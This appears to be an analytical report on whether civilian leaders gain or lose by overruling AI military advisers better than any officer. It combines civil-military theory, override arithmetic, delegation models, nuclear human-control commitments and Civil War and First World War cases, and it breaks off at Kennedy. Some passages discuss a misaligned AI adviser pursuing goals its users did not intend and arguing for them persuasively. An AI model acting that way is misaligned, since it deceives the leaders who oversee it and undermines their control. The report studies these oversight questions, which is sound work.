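# Do Civilian Overrides Help or Hurt When AI Military Advisers Are Superhuman?

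## Civilian control, military advice and what "superhuman" means here

Civilian control of the military is the principle that elected leaders, and the officials they appoint, command the armed forces. Day to day, officers study a problem, draw up options and recommend one, and a president or prime minister accepts, changes or rejects their advice. Leaders usually know far less about war than their officers do, and scholars have argued since the 1950s over how far leaders should go in questioning and overruling them. AI systems now do some of the staff work behind military advice. If they came to do it better than any officer, a leader who overruled them would be rejecting better military judgment than his or her own, and it is an open question whether that would protect the country or harm it.

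### Two theories of who decides what

The theory that American officers still learn comes from *The Soldier and the State* (1957), by the political scientist Samuel Huntington. Huntington wanted armed forces that would obey civilians and also win wars, and he called his answer "objective control". Under it, civilians decide whom to fight, when, and how much to spend, while officers decide how to fight. Huntington argued that soldiers who stay out of politics become experts in what he called the "management of violence" and learn to defer to civilian authority. Peter Feaver and Richard Kohn, in a 2021 article that National Defense University's *Civil-Military Relations* reprints for senior officers, quote a journalist's version of this arrangement: "Civilians tell us where they want to go but leave the driving to us."

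The scheme depends on a clear line between political and military questions. Risa Brooks (2020), in *Paradoxes of Professionalism*, points out that it also turns advice into a transaction in which leaders set objectives and officers supply options. Huntington even wanted officers to keep political considerations out of their analysis. Brooks thinks this is bad for strategy. During President Obama's 2009 review of the Afghan war, General Stanley McChrystal and other commanders pressed for a large counterinsurgency campaign and, according to the accounts she draws on, underplayed the political limits that weighed against it. McChrystal said ten years later that the war was the civilians' responsibility and that he, as a "technician", had needed the troops for his operational objectives. That is roughly how an officer should behave under objective control. Feaver (2015), in *The Irony of American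 Civil-Military Relations*, adds that new military technology keeps blurring the line between political and military questions, and that civilian leaders decide where to draw it in each case.

Eliot Cohen, who had studied under Huntington at Harvard, replied to him in *Supreme Command* (2002). Cohen started from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's view that politics could touch any military action, however small. If that is right, there is no military sphere for a leader to stay out of. Cohen wanted leaders and commanders to argue throughout a war, in what he called the "unequal dialogue". *Fighting Men*, Geoffrey Parker's 2002 review for The National Interest, quotes his definition, in which both sides speak bluntly, sometimes offensively, and repeatedly, while the civilian's final authority stays "unambiguous and unquestioned". Cohen drew the theory from four wartime leaders, including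 Lincoln and Clemenceau, whose quarrels with their generals turned out well.

Cohen mainly argued that civilians should question generals, though people often read him as a champion of overruling them. According to a review in the Claremont Review of Books, he accepts that a politician who tries to dictate military action almost always commits a folly, and he insists only that no military matter is closed to civilian scrutiny. Churchill, another of Cohen's four statesmen, pestered his staff with queries for five years. Yet General Hastings Ismay, secretary of the Chiefs of Staff, claimed that Churchill never once overruled his military advisers on a purely military question, a remark that Parker repeats with approval. That claim depends heavily on what counts as "purely military". Still, if Ismay was even roughly right, much of the benefit of Churchill's questioning came before the decision,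 because officers who expected hard questions prepared better answers. That would be evidence for questioning advisers, but it wouldn't show that overriding them helps.

Cohen's book also lacks any case of a civilian rejecting good military advice. *Being Wrong* (2011), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, called this "extreme selection bias" and proposed Donald Rumsfeld's handling of the Iraq invasion as the missing chapter. Cohen had written about Iraq in a 2003 afterword, where he judged that Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, had conducted an unequal dialogue with his commanders and that it had produced a swift and fairly cheap victory. Two years later, with the occupation going badly, Cohen told the *Washington Post* that he had not foreseen how incompetently the government would carry it out. By Cohen's own account, then, the dialogue took place, but nobody in it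 pressed hard enough on what would happen after Baghdad fell.

### The right to be wrong

Huntington and Cohen both argue partly from competence. Huntington trusts trained officers to win if politicians leave them alone, while Cohen trusts a good statesman to notice what officers miss. Feaver's best-known claim, from *Armed Servants* (2003), is that civilians have a right to be wrong, which requires neither assumption. Feaver and Kohn explain that officers are agents and the electorate is the ultimate principal. Civilian leaders have authority over officers because voters can choose and remove those leaders, not because they are wiser. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* quotes Feaver's statement that "even when civilians are less expert, they are still rightfully in charge."

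Feaver has applied the rule to a decision he disliked. In June 2011 Obama announced that he would withdraw troops from Afghanistan faster than his generals thought safe. In *President's Wrong Is His Right*, Feaver (2011) saw no military reason for a timetable that cut into the next summer's fighting season, and he suspected that the coming election explained it. (Feaver had worked on the National Security Council staff under George W. Bush, so he was not a neutral observer.) But he thought the procedure was sound. The officers had offered a range of options, including some they did not want to carry out, and had stated the risks of each. The president had weighed the risk of failure on the battlefield against other risks and accepted it. Feaver concluded that the president might well be wrong, and that it would then be up to the voters to act.

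The right to overrule is therefore separate from the wisdom of overruling, though people who argue about AI advisers can easily confuse the two. The right settles who decides but does not guarantee a good decision. A superhuman adviser would not change that right, because skill does not give an adviser an electoral mandate. But it might change, perhaps a great deal, how often leaders make things worse by overruling advice. Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, calls the right to be wrong the principal norm of civil-military relations in democracies, and also describes the strain it puts on officers, who must sometimes carry out what they believe to be a mistake.

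### Overrides and the grounds for them

In this report, an *override* is a leader's decision not to follow the adviser's recommendation. A leader who asks hard questions but then takes the advice has not overridden it. A *veto* is an override that only stops the recommended action, as when the adviser proposes an air strike and the leader refuses. A *substitution* replaces the recommended action with the leader's own choice, as when the leader refuses the strike and orders a blockade. Substituting well is often harder than vetoing well, because the leader has to know of something better than the strike, not just see that the strike would be worse than leaving things as they are. A president who rejects the recommended option and picks another from the same briefing paper has also made a substitution, though in that case the staff have already worked out the plan.

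A leader may have good grounds for an override in three situations. In the simplest, the adviser shares the leader's goals but is *mistaken* about the facts or the consequences. Officers make mistakes fairly often, and they disagree with each other. When Bush considered sending more troops to Iraq in 2006, some distinguished soldiers advised him to do it and others advised against it, so at least one side had misjudged. Feaver and Kohn ask which side gave the "best military advice".

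Advice can also make perfect use of the adviser's information and still be wrong for the leader, who may have aims the adviser does not fully share, or *private knowledge*, meaning relevant information the adviser lacks. Rumsfeld's demand for a smaller force to invade Iraq in 2003 rested partly on such considerations. As the Claremont Review of Books recounts, the United States had not formally committed itself to war. A slow, heavy build-up would have been politically hard to reverse, would have strained Kuwait, the only country from which the army could stage the invasion, and would have made a peaceful settlement look less likely to other governments. A planner concerned only with defeating the Iraqi army would not weigh any of this. These were real reasons for the override, but they did not make it wise, because critics had also warned that such a small force could not manage the occupation.

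The adviser may also be *misaligned*, so that its recommendations serve goals other than the leader's. Politicians have long suspected their generals of this. Feaver and Kohn report that the phrase "best military advice" can sound to civilians like a threat that the newspapers will hear about it if they refuse. Brooks, in War on the Rocks' *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, expects AI to increase this suspicion, since officers could use outputs that nobody can explain to push a strategy they already prefer. An AI adviser could also have goals of its own that its users did not intend.

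An adviser's greater ability affects these grounds very differently. It makes plain mistakes rarer but does little to make up for knowledge the leader has not shared. It also makes misalignment more dangerous, because a very able adviser with the wrong goals will argue for them well.

### Better on average

A *superhuman adviser* here means an AI system whose military recommendations are on average better than those of the best human officers. Such a system could outperform every living general over a hundred decisions and still be badly wrong about the one that starts a war. If it were never wrong, and knew and shared all of the leader's goals, no override could improve on its advice.

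It also matters which tasks the system is better at. Feaver discusses a proposal by James Golby, another scholar of civil-military relations, in which officers judge whether an option is feasible, civilians choose the ends, and the two share tasks that include reading international politics and managing escalation. Feaver doubts that anyone can fix such boundaries in advance. The division of tasks is still useful because an AI might far surpass any human staff at logistics and feasibility but be ordinary at judging how a frightened opponent will react.

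The published evaluations considered here do not measure whether any AI gives better strategic advice than the best officers. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 scenarios written by international relations experts to eight large language models and collected about 380,000 answers. They found that a model asked the same escalation question five times gave the same answer every time on only 43% of prompts, and such inconsistency is a poor quality in an adviser. But they did not grade answers as right or wrong or compare them with human answers, partly because experts themselves can disagree starkly on such questions. Consistency is also not the same as good judgment, since the most consistent model on escalation was also the one that chose nuclear use most often, though still in under 2% of its answers. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did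 compare models with national-security experts, in a wargame between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive, but this does not show whose advice was better. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies. For now the superhuman adviser is a supposition, and it is hard to test because a fair test would need an agreed way of telling good strategic advice from bad.

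### AI in military staff work by late 2026

Ordinary AI advice, by contrast, is already here. Jensen and colleagues cite two signs that language models are entering defence work. The first is a December 2025 press release in which the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, announced a platform named GenAI.mil. The second is a March 2026 *Washington Post* report whose headline described Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as "central to U.S. campaign in Iran". Neither shows that a model advises a president on strategy. AI advice is more likely to reach civilian leaders in the way Brooks foresaw, with senior officers consulting AI systems as "strategic counselors" and then briefing civilians on what they have concluded.

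*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes how officers behaved with such a system. On July 18, 2025, in a game at the US Army War College built around the army's Pacific command, one team had access to Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The instructors discouraged the team from using it at first. Once they allowed it, the players immediately asked for a plan, which looked sound but ignored the limits on their resources. They noticed the flaw half an hour into play, but one player still deferred to the system, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

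In an exercise on July 1, a class of army strategists worked out an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack and ended with a proposal far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. The students had overridden the model, but nobody can say whether their proposal was better. The facilitator noticed that they had not considered Taiwan, which was also missing from the model's output. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI is inherently unable to identify a relevant consideration unless someone supplies it. One exercise with a model from 2024 cannot support so broad a claim, especially as the students missed Taiwan too, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their own evidence anecdotal. The episode with the flawed plan, in which officers deferred to an adviser that was plainly not superhuman, should stay relevant for longer because it concerns how people treat a confident first draft.

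### What the nuclear powers have promised

Governments have made their clearest promises about human control over nuclear weapons, where a mistake would do the most harm. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, Jensen and colleagues count seven that have promised to keep the choice to use these weapons in human hands: Britain, China, France, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The other two are Israel and North Korea. The Arms Control Association collects the statements in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), and they differ a good deal. India promises that decisions about nuclear weapons will remain under human control. China says that human beings must take the ultimate responsibility. Russia says that human judgment plays a decisive role, and it objects to putting the term "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the law does not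 define it.

These promises mostly cover the decision and not the advice, though some of the wording goes further. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France undertook to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. Pakistan has endorsed a later text with the same phrase, and the United States repeated the commitment in May 2026. Read strictly, "informing" would include the intelligence assessment and the list of options. But a human can be involved in an assessment that an AI system has largely written, and no government has said how much involvement is enough. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds little clarity even on what states mean by "human-in-the-loop" or "human control". The Pentagon's 2012 definition was for weapons that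 need a human operator to select and authorise each target, and it doesn't apply well to a briefing paper.

Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. He worries that commanders short of time will receive algorithm-generated menus of options that leave out the more creative responses. A leader who chooses from such a menu still has the final say that all of these promises protect, and can refuse any option on it, but will find it hard to ask for one that no one has mentioned.

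## When overruling a better adviser pays: the arithmetic

A leader who may refuse any recommendation still has to judge when refusing will help. If there are only two options, such as striking a target or leaving it alone, a little algebra gives the condition. Let p be the probability that the adviser recommends the right option, meaning the one that would in fact serve the leader's goals better. Let f be the share of right recommendations that the leader rejects (*false overrides*), and let h be the share of wrong recommendations that the leader rejects (*caught errors*).

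With two options, rejecting the wrong one automatically selects the right one. The final decision is therefore right when the adviser was right and the leader agreed, or when the adviser was wrong and the leader objected. Its accuracy is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h.

A leader who always took the advice would have an accuracy of p. Overrides improve on that only if the errors caught, (1 − p)h, outnumber the good recommendations spoiled, pf. Rearranged, the condition is

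h/f > p/(1 − p).

The left side measures how well the leader tells bad advice from good. A leader who overrode at random would reject both at the same rate, giving a ratio of 1. The right side is the odds that the adviser is right, which rise steeply as the adviser improves.

Suppose a leader catches half of the adviser's errors and rejects a tenth of its good advice, so h = 0.5, f = 0.1 and the ratio is 5. (These rates are invented, though researchers have measured real ones for people who overrule statistical predictions.) If the adviser is right 60 times in 100, the leader corrects 20 decisions and spoils 6, which raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.74. If the adviser is right 95 times in 100, the same leader corrects 2.5 decisions on average and spoils 9.5, which lowers accuracy from 0.95 to 0.88. The leader is equally good at spotting errors in both cases, but the better adviser makes fewer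 errors to catch and gives more good advice to reject. This leader breaks even when the adviser is right five times in six.

| Adviser's accuracy (p) | Ratio h/f needed | Accuracy if h = 0.5 and f = 0.1 | Highest harmless f if h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.88 | 0.026 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.90 | 0.005 |

Even a leader who caught every one of the 95% adviser's errors would do harm by rejecting a tenth of its good advice, since that would fix 5 decisions in every 100 and spoil 9.5. So a leader with a very good adviser gains more by rejecting less good advice than by catching more errors. The table probably overstates how well the leader would do, because it holds h fixed as the adviser improves. An improving adviser is likely to stop making the obvious mistakes first, and the remaining ones will be harder for anyone else to spot.

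The results with overrides have to be compared with those of the adviser alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that many studies find people do better with AI advice than without it, but mostly because the AI was more accurate than they were, and they could have had that gain by simply following its recommendations. Cohen's one-sided choice of cases is also a problem, because calculating h/f requires counting the false overrides and the good advice that leaders accepted as well.

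### More options and unequal stakes

Most strategic decisions offer more than two options, so a leader can correctly reject the advice and still choose a wrong option. Let s be the probability that the leader's substitute is right, given that the advice was wrong. The condition becomes hs/f > p/(1 − p), so the required ratio h/f rises by a factor of 1/s. A leader who picks the right alternative half the time needs a ratio of 3 with the 60% adviser, 38 with the 95% adviser and 198 with the 99% adviser.

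The leader in the example did well with the 60% adviser, but that result doesn't hold when there are many options. If there are five and the leader picks blindly among the four the adviser did not recommend, s is 0.25 and accuracy is 0.59, slightly worse than taking the advice every time. Picking from a staff paper that has removed the bad options, or asking the adviser for its second choice, would raise s.

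Counting right and wrong decisions also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the country gains G from a well-judged strike, loses L from a misjudged one, and neither gains nor loses if it refuses to strike. Vetoes then do more good than harm on average if h/f exceeds p/(1 − p) multiplied by G/L. For a single decision, the leader should approve the strike only if the chance that it is well judged exceeds L/(L + G). *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) uses the same threshold for a boss who must approve or refuse a project.

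If a misjudged strike does 30 times as much harm as a good one does good, a leader should approve a strike only when the advice is at least about 97% likely to be right. A leader whose adviser is right 95% of the time about such strikes should therefore refuse, even though the advice is very probably correct. If each good strike gains the country one unit, approving 100 of them would gain 95 units and lose 150. The leader doesn't need to be able to spot the adviser's errors, because refusing every such strike is better than approving them all. The balance of harms can also favour following the advice. If the adviser recommends raising the alert level of the air defences, a false alarm may do little harm and a missed attack a great deal, and then the leader should agree even if the advice is probably wrong.

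This argument for the veto is limited because an adviser that knew what the leader stood to lose, and gave those losses the same weight, would have advised against the strike. Unequal stakes therefore justify an override mainly when the adviser has answered a narrower question, such as whether the strike will probably succeed, or when it weighs the losses differently from the leader. In the first case, the leader could instead ask it whether to strike given the possible losses. The second case borders on misalignment, which requires a different calculation because the errors of an adviser with other goals are not accidental.

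### Why the leader must make different mistakes

Suppose a faulty satellite report has misled the adviser, and the leader has read the same report. The leader will tend to share the adviser's error and accept the bad advice, so h will be close to zero. But f may not fall at all, because the leader can still reject good advice for poor reasons.

Independence alone is not enough, however. Suppose a leader is right 70% of the time, whether or not the adviser is right, and overrides at every disagreement. This leader catches 70% of the adviser's errors but rejects 30% of its good advice. The final decision is always the leader's own, so accuracy is 70% however good the adviser is. To gain anything from a better adviser, the leader has to override only when unusually sure. If the two options were equally likely to be right at the outset and the leader and adviser err independently, that means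 being more than 95% sure before overriding an adviser that is right 95% of the time.

When errors are not independent, even that much confidence may not be enough. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, study calibrated judges, meaning that 70% of the things a judge rates 70% likely turn out to be true. Each judge gives a probability, and a fixed rule, such as averaging the probabilities or following whichever judge is more confident, produces a yes or a no. They prove that any such rule, unless it practically always follows the same judge, will in some situations do worse than the *least* accurate judge would alone.

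The only exception is when one judge decides by default and the other, who is calibrated, steps in only when certain, because a calibrated judge who is certain is never wrong. Being 95% confident is not enough. Suppose a leader is 95% sure in each of 100 cases and is right in 95. The adviser is right in 99, including all 5 that the leader gets wrong. They disagree in 6 cases, and the leader is right in only 1 of them. The leader's confidence is calibrated across all 100 cases but far too high in the 6 where an override is possible.

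Peng and colleagues prove only that no rule is safe everywhere, so a rule may still work well in a particular job. They find this possible when the two parties' errors are independent, or when there is a record from which to learn how those errors overlap. A hospital can build such a record from thousands of scans, but a president has no comparable record of nuclear crises.

In some experiments, weaker human judges improved on better machines. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, collected human and machine classifications of 4,800 images, many of them blurred with noise. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a human's and a machine's judgments, against about 0.7 between two humans and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. Because the human and the machine tended to fail on different images, combining them often beat combining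 two humans or two machines. The advantage also depended on the gap in accuracy, and a human paired with one weak classifier did not always beat two humans.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the case of a superior adviser. Neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models were given 100 pairs of research abstracts and asked which abstract in each pair was real and which had altered results. The models were more accurate than the experts. Yet adding a human to any team of models improved it, and a model did better with a human partner than with another model, which is evidence that a less accurate judge can contribute something.

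But in that experiment a statistical formula combined the answers, using weights fitted to cases with known outcomes, so nobody overruled anybody. When the researchers removed the confidence ratings, the humans no longer reliably helped. The researchers also deliberately avoided the strongest models and chose test items on which the gap between humans and models was small, because a vastly superior teammate may leave the others nothing to add. A superhuman military adviser might be that much better than the civilians it advises.

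### Questioning instead of overruling

An objection does more good if the adviser can respond to it. Suppose the leader objects at the same rates as before, h = 0.5 and f = 0.1, but sends the question back instead of deciding it. The adviser then re-examines its work, correcting a wrong recommendation with probability u and abandoning a right one with probability v. Accuracy is now p(1 − fv) + (1 − p)hu. For the 95% adviser, with u = 0.6 and v = 0.02, accuracy rises from 0.95 to about 0.96, whereas enforcing the same objections as overrides lowered it to 0.88.

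The improvement comes from using two filters instead of one. The leader's objections are five times as likely to fall on bad advice as on good, and in this example the adviser is thirty times as likely to change its mind when it was wrong as when it was right. Multiplying the two gives a ratio of 150, far above the required 19. The leader only needs to raise a point that the adviser failed to consider and can now evaluate, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. Churchill's habit of questioning his staff may have helped in this way.

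All of this depends on the adviser keeping its answer when it is right. If it gives in to every objection, u and v are both 1 and questioning has the same effect as overruling. With u at 0.6, the 95% adviser has to keep its answer against about 84% of the leader's mistaken objections for questioning to help. A changed answer is also weak evidence of a corrected error if the system changes its answers when simply asked the same thing again, as the language models that Jensen and colleagues tested often did. And questioning takes time, which a leader facing a missile warning may not have.

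### What delegation theory adds

So far h and f have been fixed numbers. In a real organisation they depend on how much the leader studies the question and how much the adviser chooses to reveal, and economists have modelled both. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. In its model, a boss and a subordinate each put effort into learning which of several projects is best. The boss can always overrule the subordinate, but some projects are disastrous, and a boss who has learned nothing might pick one. It is therefore rational for her to approve whatever he proposes, as long as their interests overlap enough. This gives him real authority, even though she keeps formal authority.

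In the model, the leader's benefit from informing herself is proportional to 1 − αe, where e is the probability that the subordinate knows the answer and α is the fraction of her best possible payoff that she can expect from the project he prefers. With α at 0.9, that is 0.55 for a subordinate who knows the answer half the time, but only about 0.11 for one who knows it 99% of the time. So a better adviser gives the leader less reason to study the problem, and a leader who hasn't studied it will catch fewer errors. In the terms used earlier, h is likely to fall as the required ratio rises. Overload and urgency have the same effect, because a leader with too many decisions or too little time approves more of what reaches her.

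Overruling has another drawback in this model. A subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding the answer. If his interests differ enough from his boss's, he also tells her less, because she is more likely to overrule him when she is well informed. This is plausible for human officers. An AI adviser has no obvious reason to make less effort after a rejection, but the staff who feed it information and check its work might do so.

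In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe one way an ignorant boss can still use her authority. If one of the serious projects would lose her money, and the subordinate can prove which one it is, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled it out, even if she doesn't know which project is best. She is questioning him under threat of a veto, which works only when she can verify his evidence. That condition is hard to meet when a machine produces its advice by reasoning no human can follow.

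A leader could also let the adviser decide. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares this with asking for advice and then deciding, when the leader knows less than the adviser and their aims differ somewhat. Delegation does better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the leader's uncertainty, as *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) explains. The leader gives up some control by delegating, but this is usually a smaller loss than the information lost by keeping the decision.

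Suppose the best number of troops for an operation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100,000, and losses grow with the square of the error. The adviser knows the best number but always wants 5,000 more. If the leader delegates, the force is always 5,000 too large. If the leader asks for advice and then decides, the adviser can't credibly name an exact figure, because the leader would subtract 5,000 and the adviser, foreseeing this, would add 5,000 first. In the most informative equilibrium, the adviser can only indicate one of three ranges, roughly 0 to 13,000, 13,000 to 47,000, or 47,000 to 100,000. The leader picks the middle of the range and has a root-mean-square error of about 13,000. Delegation produces smaller errors until the adviser's bias reaches about 29,000, which is the root-mean-square error of a leader who decides without advice.

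Dessein adds that keeping a veto also typically leaves the leader worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This result, which would be awkward for civilian control if it held generally, depends on the model's set-up. Garfagnini and colleagues mention a 2007 model by Marino in which a veto can help even when the bias is small, because it deters the subordinate from proposing poor investments.

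Their own model has only two options, accept or reject. A leader who has no private information does equally well by asking for advice or delegating when the adviser's bias is small, and does better by keeping the decision when the bias is large. If the leader has private information, keeping the decision and hearing the advice is strictly better than delegating after seeing that information. The leader then follows the recommendation when their own evidence is middling and ignores it when that evidence is very strong either way. Elected leaders often know things their advisers don't, so this version probably describes them better than Dessein's does. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* adds another reason to keep the decision. An expert with full control investigates only what matters to the expert, but one who has to persuade someone else may gather information useful to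 both.

In a laboratory experiment by Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, managers could choose among three projects themselves or delegate the choice to workers, who alone knew which was best. Both sides wanted the same project in three of four situations and opposite ones in the fourth. Managers often kept the decision and relied on what the workers told them. This worked better than the simplest equilibrium models predicted, because workers almost always told the truth when both sides wanted the same project and distorted it mainly when interests clashed. Managers who delegated ruled out more projects in advance as a clash became more likely. The researchers think that a few trusting managers, and perhaps a few workers who disliked lying, helped keep the messages honest. Whether an AI adviser would be as candid with a leader who kept the final say depends on how its developers trained it.

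## Lincoln, Clemenceau and Kennedy: overrides that proved right

Advocates of strong civilian control usually cite leaders who caught a serious military error in time. Abraham Lincoln and Georges Clemenceau are two of the four statesmen in Cohen's book, and many people would add John F. Kennedy, who refused to bomb Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis. All three rejected advice from senior officers, and historians often admire them for it because events turned out well enough. But several of the decisions that made their reputations were choices between disagreeing generals, and at least one of the real overrides failed badly.

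### Lincoln and his generals

Lincoln took office in March 1861, after seven slave states had left the Union. A small federal garrison still held Fort Sumter, in Charleston harbour, South Carolina, but was running out of food. Winfield Scott, the general in chief and the country's most experienced soldier, advised Lincoln to give the fort up. Scott thought a relief expedition would take months to prepare and need a fleet and about 25,000 troops. The whole regular army had about 16,000. Later that month he recommended giving up Fort Pickens in Florida as well, because he thought this would reassure the slave states still in the Union. That was political advice, and Lincoln had no particular reason to think a general understood politics better than he did.

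Lincoln sent ships with food, and told the governor of South Carolina in advance that he would land no soldiers or weapons unless someone resisted. Confederate guns opened fire on April 12, before any supplies reached the fort, and the garrison surrendered the next day. Scott had been right that the fort could not hold out. But Lincoln wanted the South to start the fighting and bear the responsibility for it, according to The New York Review of Books' account of Cohen's chapter. Northerners then volunteered in large numbers. But when Lincoln called for troops, four more slave states seceded, including Virginia, the kind of loss Scott had hoped to prevent. Nobody can know whether the exchange was worth it, because that depends on how many of those states would have stayed in a Union that had abandoned its forts.

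Lincoln disagreed with professional opinion most clearly about simultaneous advances. In January 1862 he wrote to General Don Carlos Buell, who commanded in Kentucky, that the North had more men, but the South could move its men more quickly to whatever place the North attacked. The North should therefore threaten several places at once and strike wherever the enemy had weakened himself. A week earlier Henry Halleck, who commanded in the West and had written a textbook on strategy, had told Lincoln that separate columns would fail ninety-nine times in a hundred against an enemy placed between them, and that every authority he had read condemned the idea. Lincoln ordered a general advance for February 22 anyway, but most of his generals did not move on that date.

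The Union did not properly try the idea until 1864, when Ulysses S. Grant took command of all its armies and sent them forward together. Some of the smaller columns failed, but the Confederates could no longer move troops from a quiet front to a threatened one, and within a year they had lost the war. Halleck's textbook rule came from the Napoleonic Wars, before railways and the telegraph, and Lincoln had no such training to unlearn. According to the Claremont Review of Books, he also understood better than his officers how much the rifle's longer range would expose charging infantry to fire.

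Lincoln argued with George McClellan, who commanded the main army in the East, over both the pace of the war and its aims. McClellan believed the Confederates outnumbered him, and sometimes thought they had about twice their real strength. In the spring of 1862 he proposed to take his army by sea to the peninsula south-east of Richmond, the Confederate capital. Lincoln preferred an overland march that would have kept the army between the enemy and Washington, but he gave way and kept back one corps to guard the city. The campaign failed that summer. In July McClellan advised Lincoln in writing to leave slavery alone. In September, after McClellan had stopped a Confederate invasion at Antietam, Lincoln announced that he would free the slaves in rebel territory. Lincoln also dismissed another officer for suggesting that the war was only meant to keep the armies busy until the two sides compromised.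 He then spent six weeks urging McClellan to pursue the enemy, and removed him in early November.

Lincoln was probably right about McClellan, but he had no better general ready. McClellan's successor, Ambrose Burnside, had already refused the command twice because he doubted his own ability. Five weeks after taking over, he lost more than 12,000 men in a hopeless attack at Fredericksburg. In the last section's terms, Lincoln was good at recognizing bad advice (a high *h*) but poor at picking the alternative (a low *s*). He tried two more commanders over more than a year before he brought Grant east.

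In May 1862 Lincoln also tried to direct a campaign by telegraph. Thomas "Stonewall" Jackson, with about 17,000 Confederates, had driven a Union force out of the Shenandoah Valley. General Irvin McDowell was about to march with about 40,000 men to join McClellan outside Richmond. Lincoln stopped him and ordered half the force west to cut off Jackson's retreat, while John C. Frémont was to help block it from the other side of the mountains. McDowell protested that he would gain nothing in the valley and lose much where he was. Frémont took a different road from the one Lincoln had ordered. Jackson slipped between the two columns and then beat parts of both on successive days in June, and McClellan never got most of McDowell's men. Although the plan looked reasonable on a map, it depended on how fast tired troops could move on muddy mountain roads, which the generals on the spot could judge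 better than Lincoln.

According to the Claremont Review of Books, Cohen's own account suggests that Lincoln interfered so much because he was more competent than his generals, and that he might well have left the war to them if they had been up to the job. If so, his record mainly supports overruling advisers who are less competent than the leader.

### Clemenceau between Foch and Pétain

Clemenceau became prime minister of France in November 1917, after mutinies in the army and with Russia dropping out of the war. According to The New York Review of Books, Cohen found that Clemenceau spent about one day a week at the front, more than any other war leader on record, partly to judge his generals for himself and remove the worn-out ones. His two best commanders disagreed about how to fight. Ferdinand Foch believed in attacking, while Philippe Pétain, the French commander in chief, wanted to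 hold the front line thinly and fight the main battle some distance behind it, where the enemy's guns would do less damage.

Several army commanders resisted Pétain's defence in depth because it meant giving up French soil that their men had died to take. Clemenceau backed Pétain, overruling some generals but supporting the officer responsible for the front. On May 27, 1918, the Germans attacked at the Chemin des Dames, a ridge north-east of Paris. General Denis Duchêne had packed his troops into the forward positions against Pétain's instructions, and Pétain had not forced him to comply. German artillery destroyed the forward troops, and the attackers advanced about 20 kilometres in a day. In July another French army emptied its front trenches before a German attack east of Reims, and that attack failed almost at once. Clemenceau had been right to back Pétain, though his support had not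 been enough to make Duchêne obey.

The choice of Foch for the supreme command was not an override either, because senior French generals disagreed about what to do and the British, the ally in most danger, wanted Foch. On March 21, 1918, the Germans broke through the British front and threatened to separate the British from the French. Pétain was pessimistic and prepared to protect Paris, even at the risk of losing contact with the British. Foch wanted to fight where the armies stood. On March 26, at Doullens, the Allied leaders gave Foch the task of coordinating their armies, and the British commander, Douglas Haig, supported the appointment.

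After the defeat in May, deputies in Paris demanded that someone be punished. Foch was an obvious target because he had kept his reserves farther north, where he expected the next attack. Clemenceau defended him and Pétain in parliament on June 4, while Duchêne lost his command. On July 18 Foch launched the counter-attack that put the Germans on the defensive for the rest of the war. Clemenceau deserves credit for not interfering. He had decided that Foch was the better judge of the campaign as a whole and did not let one bad result change his mind. In October he was less patient and urged Foch to complain to President Wilson about the slow progress of the American commander, John Pershing. Foch declined, and the war ended three weeks later.

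Cohen writes that managing the two marshals took "a stream of decisions" rather than a single choice between them, and the Claremont Review of Books agrees. A leader who arbitrates like this does not need to know more about war than his generals. He has to judge which of two experts is more likely to be right in each dispute, and each expert will point out the weak spots in the other's case.

Clemenceau's clearest override came after the fighting stopped. Foch wanted France to make the Rhine its military frontier. Clemenceau sympathised, but he knew that Britain and the United States would not accept it and that France needed them. Foch suggested that Clemenceau tell the allies he could not act against the wishes of his military adviser, which would have given the adviser a veto over the prime minister. When that failed, Foch started a press campaign. Clemenceau shut him out of most of the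 negotiations, ignored his threat to resign, and accepted British and American promises to defend France instead.

Reviewers of Cohen's book disagree about whether this was wise. One, in The New York Review of Books, thinks the treaty would have been worse if Foch had got his way. Another, in the Claremont Review of Books, thinks events vindicated Foch, who called the settlement an armistice for twenty years. The American Senate never ratified the guarantee to France, and the British promise lapsed with it, so the alliance for which Clemenceau had given up the Rhine did not last. But, as Cohen says, Foch never answered the objection that France would have had to break with its allies to get what he wanted. More than a century later, people who know the outcome still cannot agree whether this was a caught error or a false override.

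### Kennedy and the Joint Chiefs

On October 14, 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Five days later Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who were the heads of the armed services and their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor. He secretly taped the meeting, and *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow 2001) prints the transcript with notes.

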